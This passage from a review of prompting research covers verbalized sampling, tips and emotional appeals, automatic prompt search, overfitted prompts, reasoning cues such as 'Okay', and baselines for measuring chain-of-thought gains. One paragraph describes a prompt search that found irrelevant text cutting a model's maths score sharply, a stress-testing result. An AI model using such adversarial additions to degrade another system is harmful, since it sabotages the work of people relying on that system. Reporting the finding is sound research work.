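| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The middle column shows what happens when the prompt asks for a list without probabilities. This accounts for over 90% of the gain for jokes but almost none of it for stories, so asking for probabilities seems to add something for stories.

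That advantage does not carry over to every task. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) uses simple questions with many valid answers to compare the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities and Verbalized Sampling covered 77.6%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. A plain request is therefore probably the better way to get an exhaustive list.

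The basic version of Verbalized Sampling made answers more varied but somewhat lowered the quality of the writing. The loss was smaller in larger models, and a version that first asked for step-by-step thinking avoided it. The added variety can also be useful in training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 maths problems and then trained a small Qwen model on them. The small model's score on three maths tests was 40.7% before this training. The score fell to 34.5% when GPT-4.1 had written the problems one at a time, but rose to 42.1% when it had written them in lists and to 45.5% when it had used Verbalized Sampling.

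### Money, threats and emotion

In late 2023, a social media post suggested that models answer better when offered a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes an early experiment with offers of $1 to $1,000 for "a perfect response". Offering a tip has since become standard prompting advice, but current evidence suggests it isn't worth following.

In the broadest recent test, *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudokus and counting zeros in a table. Each model did each task 20 times per condition. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised a bonus of $0.50 per correct answer, 68.1% when it said there was no payment, and 68.5% when it didn't mention money. Telling the models that they were human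 participants made no difference either, with or without pay.

With 3,680 answers per condition, the experiment could have missed an average effect of a point or two. Half of the eight tasks also left little room for improvement, because the models scored 90% or more on them with the ordinary prompt. They scored 100% on addition, so no bonus could raise that score.

Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model has no effort to adjust, since each query starts a fixed computational process. That goes too far, because a model can do more computation by writing more before it answers. In this experiment, the researchers limited how much it could write by cutting off responses at 2,048 tokens, including reasoning. If an offer of money had made a model think for 5,000 tokens, its response would have counted as a failure. The result is good evidence that tips don't help on short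 tasks, but weaker evidence about long ones.

Nahum and colleagues found that threatening a financial loss made answers longer and, in four of their five models, improved performance and effort more than offering a $1,000 reward did. But the effects of rewards, punishments, guilt and encouragement varied between models, and many were not statistically significant. Their grader also scored "effort" directly, so a longer answer could get credit for looking thorough. These results don't support adding a threat to a prompt by default.

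Emotional openings have about as little effect. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy usually stayed close to the baseline in all three models they tested, especially on grade-school maths and medical questions. It varied more on questions about social situations, where the user's feelings might seem relevant. Stronger wording ("extremely" angry rather than angry) changed little. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) also reports shifts of about 2% or less from emotional additions such as encouragement and anger.

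Zhao and colleagues got more reliable gains by training a small network to choose an emotion for each question. This suggests that the wording has some effect on individual answers, and that these effects mostly cancel out in the average. But the network learned from questions with known answers, so users may not be able to pick a helpful emotion by intuition.

Research on politeness is similarly inconsistent. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports that very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, usually by a small margin. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) reports that some models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better with rude prompts. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, over ten runs on 570 questions, GPT-4o averaged 88.7% accuracy with polite wording and 89.0% with rude wording, a difference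 well within the variation between runs. Tone had a clearer effect on length, with GPT-5 nano averaging 1,366 tokens for polite prompts and 1,199 for rude ones. Neither rudeness nor extra politeness is a reliable way to improve accuracy.

### Searching for the wording automatically

Nobody has to guess which sentence will work, because a program can try many of them. In *OPRO*, short for "Optimization by PROmpting", Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used one language model to write instructions for another. The process has four steps:

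1. The optimizer model reads earlier instructions and their scores, sorted from worst to best, along with a few example questions.
2. It proposes several new instructions, typically eight.
3. The program tests each new instruction on a set of training questions.
4. It adds the new instructions and scores to the list, keeps the best ones, and repeats the process until scores stop improving.

The most famous result was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Google's PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% on the GSM8K maths problems with this wording, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction. Mentioning a deep breath probably wasn't essential, since the model scored 79.9% with "Break this down." It scored only 58.8% with another human-written instruction, which asked it to work "in a step by step way." These differences come from an old base model and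 may not hold for current models.

Newer methods use much more than a score. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs the current prompt on a few training questions and collects the model's reasoning, its answers and any feedback, such as error messages from code. A language model uses this record to diagnose the failures and rewrite the prompt. GEPA then runs the new prompt on the same questions. If the score improves, it adds the prompt to a pool and tests it on a larger set of questions that it uses to select prompts.

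In *GEPA*, the program keeps every prompt that does best on at least one selection question, unless another prompt matches or beats it on every question. It picks one of these at random to build on, with better odds for prompts that lead on more questions, because always building on the prompt with the best average can trap the search in one approach. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the highest average.

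For GPT-4.1 mini, this raised the average score on six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%. The largest gain, from 38.0% to 69.0%, was on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. On a set of 30 competition maths problems, the score rose from 49.3% to 59.3%, equivalent to solving three more problems. Prompts that the program had developed with the much smaller Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score, by 9 points, so their benefit wasn't specific to one model.

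These gains are much larger than those from tips or emotional appeals, but the prompts are not brief. One HotpotQA prompt began as a single line asking for a search query. The prompt search expanded it into about a page of task-specific advice on what the first document search usually misses, with examples such as looking up the population of the whole Madeira archipelago when the first document covers only one parish. A developer may want exactly that, but much of the gain comes from the added advice and can't count as a latent ability.

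Agrawal and colleagues also searched for additions that would make a model fail. They found a prompt with irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins that cut GPT-5 mini's score on competition maths from 76% to 10%. The model could still do maths, but it ended most of its responses with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

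### Fitting the prompt to the test

A program that tries enough prompts will find some that look good by luck. Suppose 100 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on a separate random set of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high. The winning prompt will then score over 81% on average, despite being no better than the rest. The inflation is smaller, but doesn't disappear, when all the prompts are tested on the same questions, because their scores tend to rise and fall together.

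The search can also fit prompts to real features of the test questions that don't help elsewhere. *TextReg* (2026) describes how optimized prompts grow longer and collect narrow rules from individual examples. Such a prompt may still do well on new questions from the same source but worse on harder or slightly different tasks, which an ordinary held-out test would not reveal.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) suggests that edited prompts keep only part of their gain on new questions. In 17 runs that produced an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the questions that guided the search and by 5.2 points on new test questions. Of the 12 prompts that improved results on the first set, three made test results worse. Copying was not the main cause, since 16 of the 19 prompts in the full study contained no eight-word sequence from the benchmark.

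A prompt search can lower performance even when it uses separate questions for selection. A variant of *GEPA* that merges successful prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's test score on instruction following from 36.9% to 28.2%. It had selected the new prompt because that prompt did at least as well as the original on the selection questions.

The standard protection is to use one set of questions to write prompts, a second to choose between them, and a third to test the chosen prompt once. A person who tries twenty wordings by hand and reports the best needs the same protection as a program. If the prompt is meant for more than one kind of task, the third set should include questions from a different source.

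## Why can a few words change so much?

In Kojima and colleagues' original tests, the single word "First," raised scores almost as much as "Let's think step by step", even though it gives no advice. The best explanation so far is that a prompt gives the model evidence about what kind of text comes next. Language models have learned to continue many kinds of text, including answer keys, worked solutions and forum arguments, and they reach correct answers far more often in some kinds than in others. A few words can therefore raise scores by changing which kind the model writes.

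### Choosing among kinds of text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) put this idea into mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain why GPT-3, after reading "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody explicitly trained it to learn from examples. They argue that the ability comes from learning to predict ordinary text. To predict the next word of a short biography, a model has to recognise that the text is a biography, where a nationality often follows a name. The examples in the prompt help it recognise the same pattern.

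Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind of document a "concept", but for prompts "task" is a clearer word. The probability of an answer is then a weighted average over tasks:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(task | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, task)

The sum runs over all the tasks the model has learned. The first factor is how strongly the prompt points to a task, and the second is how likely the answer would be if the model were doing that task.

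Suppose a model has seen maths questions in only two settings: answer keys, where a bare number follows the question, and worked solutions, where the steps come first. The model is right 20% of the time when it writes an answer key and 80% of the time when it writes a worked solution. If the prompt makes an answer key 70% likely, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 38%.

Now the evaluator starts the reply with a word that opens 40% of worked solutions but only 2% of answer keys. The word is 20 times as common in worked solutions, so by Bayes' rule the odds of a worked solution rise from 3:7 to 60:7, a probability of about 90%. Accuracy rises to about 74%, although the model has not improved at either task. However, choosing between these two tasks cannot raise accuracy above 80%.

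Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, adding examples to a prompt makes the right task outweigh the wrong ones. The weight of a wrong task relative to the right one shrinks roughly as exp(n × r), where n is the number of examples and r is a negative number that measures how badly the wrong task fits each example. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the right task is among those it learned. Their experiments used small networks and artificial data, and their prompts contained examples rather than instructions, so applying the result to "think step by step" goes beyond what they showed.

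The formula is also very flexible. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) counts any hidden information that helps prediction as a concept. The formula follows from probability theory and holds however one divides text into tasks, so it explains something only if researchers can identify the kinds of text a model has learned and predict which of them a given word will select.

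Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain failures such as the car wash mistake. Training text often links short distances with walking, so "50 meters" may suggest an ordinary question about transport, and that reading can outweigh the rarer one in which the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model.

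Hu and colleagues' proof that the common reading wins relies on the strong assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the odds between the two readings. Given that assumption, the more frequent reading wins more or less by definition. The assumption also implies that a prompt scaffold can help little, since it would help by changing those odds. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when the model has seen both cues together in training. The direct test of this kind of explanation is to change the training text and see whether the effect of a word changes too.

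### Two tokens that nearly double a score

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, published in October 2026, reports such a test. Most of it uses Olmo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the training data. The researchers had noticed that half of the model's correct answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of the incorrect ones.

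The model added the full stop because the prompt ended without one, but the white space after it was what mattered. After a blank line, the model nearly always wrote "Okay" and started to reason, and it got 72% of these answers right. It got 25% right after a single line break, when it often wrote "Answer" or "Problem" instead.

This could just mean that the model uses blank lines on easier problems, although the gap was similar on problems where both openings occurred. To find out, the researchers split each response into two parts:

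p(opening, continuation | prompt) = p(opening | prompt) × p(continuation | prompt, opening)

A prefill fixes the opening of a model's response, so any change in accuracy shows how well the model continues from that opening, even if the model would rarely have produced it without the prefill.

The researchers looked for good openings, or cues, without using any correct answers. They first collected the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was most likely to write. For each, they sampled 16 responses to each of 30 training problems and measured how much the final answers disagreed, using Shannon entropy:

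H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of responses that give answer a. If all 16 agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, H is 1 bit. The researchers chose the opening with the lowest average H, reasoning that correct answers tend to agree more than mistakes do. For Olmo this was the full stop and blank line followed by "Okay", which averaged 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 for no cue. When they later scored 500 possible openings on MATH-500, the best one beat this choice by only 1.1 points.

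For Qwen3-14B, another base model, the search picked "Alright,". The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct and includes a version of each model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) for comparison.

| Test | Olmo, no cue | Olmo, cue | Olmo, RL | Qwen, no cue | Qwen, cue | Qwen, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
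| AMC 23 (competition) | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

Two tokens that contain no advice raised Olmo's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above that of its RL version. The tokens also helped Olmo with code, although the search for them had used only maths problems. The RL version still did better on the harder competitions.

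The gain was large partly because Olmo's ordinary openings were so poor. Without the cue, it often gave a number immediately or repeated part of the prompt. It could already solve 94% of the MATH-500 problems in at least one of 16 attempts, so the cue mostly made success more reliable. This resembles the invented example, where accuracy rises because the model stops writing answer keys.

Longer responses don't explain the gain. The cue increased the average length from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings produced responses twice that long and scored lower than using no cue. The researchers also rescored the responses after cutting them all off at the same length. The cued model did better at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards, and it reached the RL model's accuracy at about half the limit. An odd opening isn't enough either, since pairs of random tokens scored between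 27% and 42%.

### What reinforcement learning changed

If a base model can do this well after two tokens, much of the effect of reinforcement learning may come from making those tokens more likely. The researchers tested this by training both base models with reinforcement learning. The probability that Olmo would open with its cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and the probability that Qwen3-14B would open with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58.

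They then gave the base and RL models identical text and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The difference was largest at the first two tokens and small afterwards. In a more direct test, they let one model write the opening, up to two tokens after the first blank line, and the other model write the rest. These are the results for Olmo on MATH-500:

| Opening | Rest of the response | Correct (%) |
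|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7 |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7 |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7 |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1 |

Nearly all of the gain depended on the opening. When the RL model had to continue from a base model's opening, it was hardly better than the base model. Changing a single weight matrix in the base model to make the cue very likely, without any reinforcement learning, gave similar accuracy to the prefill.

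Their larger RL model, trained from Olmo-3-32B, had learned its good opening only for the prompt used in training. It scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with that prompt and 54.3% with another ordinary prompt. Adding the cue to the second prompt raised the score to 92.4%. Someone who tested the model with only the second prompt, without the cue, could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning had taught it very little.

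The opening matters less on hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model got 10.0% right and its RL counterpart 19.3%. Starting the base model's response with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, a gain about 35% as large as the one from RL.

Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the responses, but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered about 90% of the gain. All of these responses also began with "Alright", so the later tokens accounted for the additional 5.2 points. Small average differences between models can evidently matter a lot when they fall at the right places in a long solution.

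The two studies do not directly conflict. "Alright" may not be the best opening for this model, since Zhang and colleagues took it from the RL model's habits, while the cue study's search picked "To determine" for the same base model with a similar prompt. Zhang and colleagues also allowed only about a quarter as many tokens per response as the cue study did. But Olmo's results on AIME point the same way as theirs. A good opening can get a model to start reasoning, but on hard problems the model still has to make good choices later.

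*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes the broader claim that training mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has. In its method, a base model writes the response while a classifier built from a reasoning model controls when to switch on particular kinds of reasoning. The AIME results are easier to reconcile with this claim than with the idea that everything depends on the first two tokens.

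### How "chicken" became a reasoning cue

The researchers found a likely explanation for the cue's effect in Olmo's mid-training data, the smaller and more selective mix of text that developers use near the end of base-model training. It contains many long solutions written by other models, and 83% of these solutions begin with "Okay". To test this explanation, the researchers went back to the checkpoint before mid-training and trained three versions of Olmo on 10 billion tokens each.

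The first version used the original text. For the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The third kept that change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers. This redirected "Okay" from long solutions to quiz questions. MATH-500 scores were as follows, with each word placed after the full stop and blank line:

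| Opening | Original text | "Okay" renamed | "Okay" redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Hmm" | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

In the original version, the model produced a problem about chicken nuggets after "Chicken". After the renaming, it continued with phrases such as "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem it had been given. It still described a chicken as a bird when asked to complete a definition. But when given "Dinner was almost ready. Chicken", it continued with ", I'm going to go get my coat", as if the word were "Okay".

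After the redirection, "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of answering the one in the prompt, and accuracy fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that the training text caused the effect, because the three versions started from the same checkpoint and saw the same documents in the same order.

These scores are low because the researchers used only a tenth of the normal mid-training data. When they repeated the renaming with the full 100 billion tokens, "Chicken" scored 76.9%, compared with 18.2% in the unedited model. Similar edits worked on SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model from a different developer.

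The same method worked on an instruction. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training text, trained Olmo again, and put "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt with no prefill. Olmo scored 16.5% on MATH-500 with this prompt, up from 6.4% before the edit. With "Think step by step", it scored 14.9%, up from 12.2%, so the substituted phrase had become at least as useful as the standard instruction.

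This result is weaker than the one for "chicken". All four scores are low, and no condition omitted both phrases, so it is hard to say how much the instructions added. The edits also had side effects. Accuracy with no cue rose by about 10 points after "okay" was renamed, and the researchers could not establish why.

### When the word disappears but the effect remains

"Okay" kept working even after it no longer appeared next to reasoning, contrary to what a simple theory of association would predict. In the version where "chicken" had replaced it everywhere, "Okay" still scored 38.3%. The model's probability of writing the word at that point by itself had fallen to about 1 in 2 million, but it reasoned as well as before if someone else supplied it.

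"Hmm" is even harder to explain. It worked about as well as "Okay", although it opens only 13 of the roughly 149,000 long solutions in the mid-training data and "Okay" opens more than 120,000.

Earlier training probably explains both results. "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training. At that stage, the model was most likely to continue "Okay" as "Okay, so I'm not sure" and "Hmm" as "Hmm, I'm not sure what". Both words already led to the kind of text in which someone thinks a problem through. Mid-training seems to have made the model better at continuing that kind of text, whichever word introduced it.

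So a cue can work without having appeared before thousands of worked solutions, because the model has learned that it is used like another word that did. That is still an effect of training data, but a less mechanical one than the comparison with Pavlov's dogs in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* suggests.

The cue's position also matters. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a response, accuracy was about 70%. From the third paragraph on, it was 23 to 30%, below the 38% without the cue. By then, the earlier paragraphs may have given the model stronger evidence about what kind of text it was writing.

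### Evidence from inside models

If a cue selects a kind of text, the model's internal state should resemble its state when reading that kind of text. The researchers recorded Olmo's internal states while it read training documents. Then, at points throughout its responses, they found the ten recorded states most similar to its current one. Right after the "Okay" cue, 92% of the matches came from long reasoning solutions, compared with 59% without a cue. The difference was smaller but still present about 1,000 tokens later.

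Similarity to documents about how to reason did not guarantee good reasoning. With the opening "Problem", the model moved towards such documents but scored 6.3%. In one response, it restated the task and listed sensible steps but never calculated the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) intervened directly on a model's internal state. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which have a recognisable theme. One feature in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, was active on words such as "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation, mostly in conversations.

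They strengthened this feature at every token while the model played Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the feature in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%. With the feature strengthened, the model's output contained more self-questioning, more checks of its work and more changes of approach.

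The change contained no arithmetic and no advice, so this is good evidence that a shift in the style of reasoning can double a score. Kim and colleagues also argue that reasoning models do well because they simulate a conversation between different points of view. The steering result supports this only modestly, because randomly chosen conversational features beat randomly chosen non-conversational ones by just 4.2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from something more specific to the surprise feature. The reason may simply be that text with many expressions of surprise tends to show people noticing mistakes.

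The result also comes from one kind of puzzle, in a model that had already learned to reason. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) shows why that earlier training matters. A direction found in a base model's internal state made the related reasoning model backtrack (abandon one approach and try another), but it did not have this effect in the base model. The base model had the representation but did not use it to backtrack, so training adds at least something beyond a better choice of opening.

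### How far the cue results reach

The strongest results come from small open-weight base models, and the data-edit results come from only two of them. Both were trained on data that included long solutions with very regular openings. Such data is probably unusually good at creating cues, because the same few words repeatedly come before the same kind of text.

Other models responded much less. With the same prompt, none of the openings tested got Llama-3.1-8B above 2% on MATH-500. The search scored the end-of-text token highest, presumably because 16 missing answers count as perfect agreement. Four worked examples raised the score to 18.7%, but adding a cue to them lowered it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training on mathematics, already wrote out solutions and gained only 2 or 3 points.

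Later training has usually fixed how chat and reasoning models begin their responses. The cue added 1.6 points to the chat version of Olmo and nothing to its reasoning version. But with built-in thinking turned off, an "Okay" prefill raised Qwen3-4B from 84.2% to 91.7% and Qwen3-14B from 87.3% to 93.5%, and roughly doubled the length of their responses. With thinking on, it made no difference. Lei and colleagues found something similar for the instruction to think step by step, which helped mainly where a model no longer reasoned by default.

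Nobody has run the data edits on a model near the current frontier, and outsiders can't, because the training data are not public. It is reasonable to expect that frontier models also learn associations of this kind, but these experiments don't show how strongly a single opening still affects them.

### Do instructions work through their meaning?

The cue results count against the simplest form of the idea that a model reads "think step by step", understands the advice and follows it. "Okay" contains no advice, and it beat openings that did. When the researchers used the prompt-search program GEPA to write an opening for Olmo, the result was "Let's analyze the problem carefully.", which scored 67.0% on MATH-500, compared with 77.9% for "Okay", even though GEPA had access to the correct answers during its search. For Qwen3-14B, GEPA wrote a paragraph about structure, precision and checking,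 which scored 79.3%, compared with 86.6% for "Alright,".

Still, the "duck duck goose" experiment doesn't show that meaning is irrelevant. The edit replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training text, including in instructions, recipes and worked solutions. A person who grew up reading such text would reasonably conclude that "duck duck goose" means "step by step". If the meaning of a phrase comes from how people use it, the edit gave the new phrase the old one's meaning rather than removing the meaning from the instruction.

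The experiment does rule out the idea that the English meaning of an instruction affects the model independently of its training. This matters in practice because people tend to judge prompts by how sensible they sound, and a sentence that sounds like excellent advice can still steer the model toward a kind of text where it does badly.

Association with a fixed phrase is also a poor explanation for instructions with specific content. Jo's four headings made Claude write down a goal about that particular car, and the headings had probably not often come before car wash questions in training. Agents read in Fulcrum's note that a score of around 4 was far from the best, which could help only if it affected how they interpreted their own scores. In such cases, the model has to combine the instruction with the problem it is given.

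The task-inference formula can account for both. General encouragement to reason may mostly change the first factor, by making careful solutions more likely than quick answers. An instruction with specific content can also change the second factor, because it gives the model new information to use within the task.

A better test of meaning would use wording the model has never seen. Researchers could remove "step by step" and every common equivalent from the training text, then try an unfamiliar paraphrase such as "do not move on until each part is settled". If the paraphrase worked as well as the familiar phrase does in an unedited model, the model would have to be getting the advice from the individual words. If it did nothing, that would be much stronger evidence for learned associations than "duck duck goose" is.

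## What should a prompted score be compared with?

A lift is the difference between two scores, so the comparison condition matters as much as the scaffold. With its built-in reasoning turned off, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max gained either 2.7 or 16.0 points on competition maths from "Let's think step by step", depending on how the evaluators got the direct answers used for comparison. The model, questions and instruction were the same both times.

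Both figures come from *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* by Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026). In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they checked, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning before the supposedly direct answer.

### Requested and forced answers

Ariel and colleagues ran every question in three conditions. In the first, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the requested baseline, it asked for the final answer without any working, but the model could still write at length. In the forced baseline, the request was the same, but the researchers wrote the opening of the answer box themselves and cut the model off after 16 more tokens, which is enough for a few words but leaves no room for reasoning.

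Their main panel had 29 open-weight models from five families, with up to 35 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the experiment on six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, and on Qwen4-Max. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500, HotpotQA and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Each condition used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that differed in wording and layout, and the researchers averaged each model's lift across the templates.

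Many models did not follow the request for a bare answer. On average, 43% of replies on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard ran past 16 tokens. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Even with an instruction not to show any working "under any circumstances", a third of replies were long.

A long reply doesn't always contain reasoning. An AI judge found a step towards the answer in 63% of the long replies on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the others only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Almost none of the short replies contained such a step, so the share of long replies is an upper limit on how often a model reasoned.

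Lei and colleagues found the same problem with different models. Models told to answer without any reasoning still showed reasoning in 62% of their replies to open-ended questions. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 10.5% of a set of multiple-choice maths questions. This rose to 62.5% when the researchers rewrote them as yes/no questions and fell to zero when they removed the options. The amount of reasoning in a requested baseline can therefore vary widely between tests, even for one model.

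### How reasoning in the baseline shrinks the lift

Asking a model to reason adds less to its score if it already reasons in the comparison condition. On the same MATH-500 questions, the panel's forced answers were correct 17.7% of the time, its long requested replies 38.0%, and its step-by-step answers 46.9%.

Ariel and colleagues use this to estimate one lift from the other. Let C be accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, F accuracy in the forced baseline, R accuracy in the requested baseline, and w the share of long requested replies. If long replies are as accurate as step-by-step ones, and short replies are as accurate as forced ones, then

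R ≈ wC + (1 − w)F

and so

C − R ≈ (1 − w)(C − F).

Qwen4-Max gave long replies to 79% of the MATH-500 questions, and its lift over the forced baseline was 16.0 points. The formula gives 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7 (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9). On a smaller set of 100 questions per test, the figures for Qwen4-Max were as follows:

| Test | Long replies (%) | Lift over requested | Lift over forced | Forced lift × (1 − w) |
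|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |

The correction is useful because it needs only the lengths of the replies, not the right answers. But its assumptions are rough. It treats long replies as if they were as accurate as step-by-step ones, though across the panel they were less accurate, as the MATH-500 figures show. It also assumes that reasoning helps about as much on questions that get long replies as on the rest, although models wrote more on harder questions.

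The correction failed on HotpotQA, where many answers are long names. Only 20% of the long replies there contained reasoning, so length was a poor sign of it. The median lift from step-by-step reasoning was also only 0.7 points, which left hardly anything to correct. When the researchers used the forced lifts to predict which model in each pair had the larger requested lift, they got 84 of 406 pairs wrong without the correction and 88 wrong with it.

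### Lifts that change order or sign

The choice of baseline also affects which models seem to benefit most, because some models reason unprompted much more than others. When Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models in the panel, switching the baseline reversed which of the two gained more in 20% of pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500, 18% on BIG-Bench Hard and 21% on HotpotQA.

On MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs that differed by more than 5 points under both baselines still changed order, so the reversals were not limited to near-ties. Switching between two random templates reversed only 4 to 8% of pairs on the three main tests.

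This could hurt a company that can afford step-by-step reasoning for only some of its models. Suppose its products normally ask for just the answer, and it gives reasoning to the third of the panel with the largest forced lifts. On MATH-500, it would gain 13.1 fewer points per chosen model than if it had chosen by requested lifts.

The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an effect. Showing models five solved GSM8K problems, with answers but no working, lowered accuracy by 5.7 points within the requested baseline but raised it by 2.9 points within the forced baseline. The examples led models to reply briefly, cutting the share of long replies from 44% to 4%. This removed reasoning that models would otherwise have written in the requested condition, but in the forced condition they wrote none even without the examples. On HotpotQA, step-by-step reasoning scored an average of 0.9 points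 above the requested baseline but 1.3 points below the forced one.

Whether stronger models appear to benefit more also depends on the baseline, and the true relationship remains unclear. On MATH-500, each extra point of baseline accuracy went with 1.07 more points of lift when Ariel and colleagues used the forced baseline, but only 0.03 when they used the requested one. But when they compared different sizes of the same model, lift rose with size in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline and in only four under the forced one.

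### Choosing the baseline

Someone deciding whether to add a sentence to a prompt should compare it with the prompt they already use. If that prompt asks for only the answer, the requested baseline is the right comparison. If it says nothing about showing working, the comparison prompt shouldn't either. When Ariel and colleagues gave no instruction about showing working, every reply on GSM8K was long, so w = 1 and their formula predicts no lift. Lei and colleagues also found that models with thinking off reasoned in nearly all their replies to open-ended maths questions when the prompt didn't discourage it.

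The forced baseline is better for measuring how much written reasoning contributes. The Wharton group's comparison with a "direct answer" prompt may have understated that contribution, even though it overstated what most users would gain from adding the sentence.

But forcing an answer can do more than remove the reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote out any working when asked for just the answer, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers started the reply for it. Starting the reply evidently changed how the model answered, so we can learn little about reasoning from the difference between its two baselines.

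A score is even harder to interpret when researchers start the model's answer but let it continue. Lei and colleagues began replies with "The answer is" and an open answer box, and average accuracy on open-ended maths across four models fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. Some models reasoned inside the box, while others gave an answer, reasoned afterwards and then revised it. The researchers scored the first box, so the low score was partly due to models reasoning after it, when corrections no longer counted.

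The choice is becoming harder to avoid because, according to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. An evaluator can still ask these models for a direct answer, or write the beginning of one if the software allows it, but no setting guarantees a direct answer.

When it isn't clear how a model will be used, Ariel and colleagues suggest splitting a small trial evenly between the two baselines. On GSM8K, the worst-case loss from choosing models this way was 1.8 points per chosen model, compared with 2.8 for the better of the two single-baseline trials. Neither baseline tests whether the scaffold itself contained part of the answer, so that requires separate controls.

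### Wording and layout

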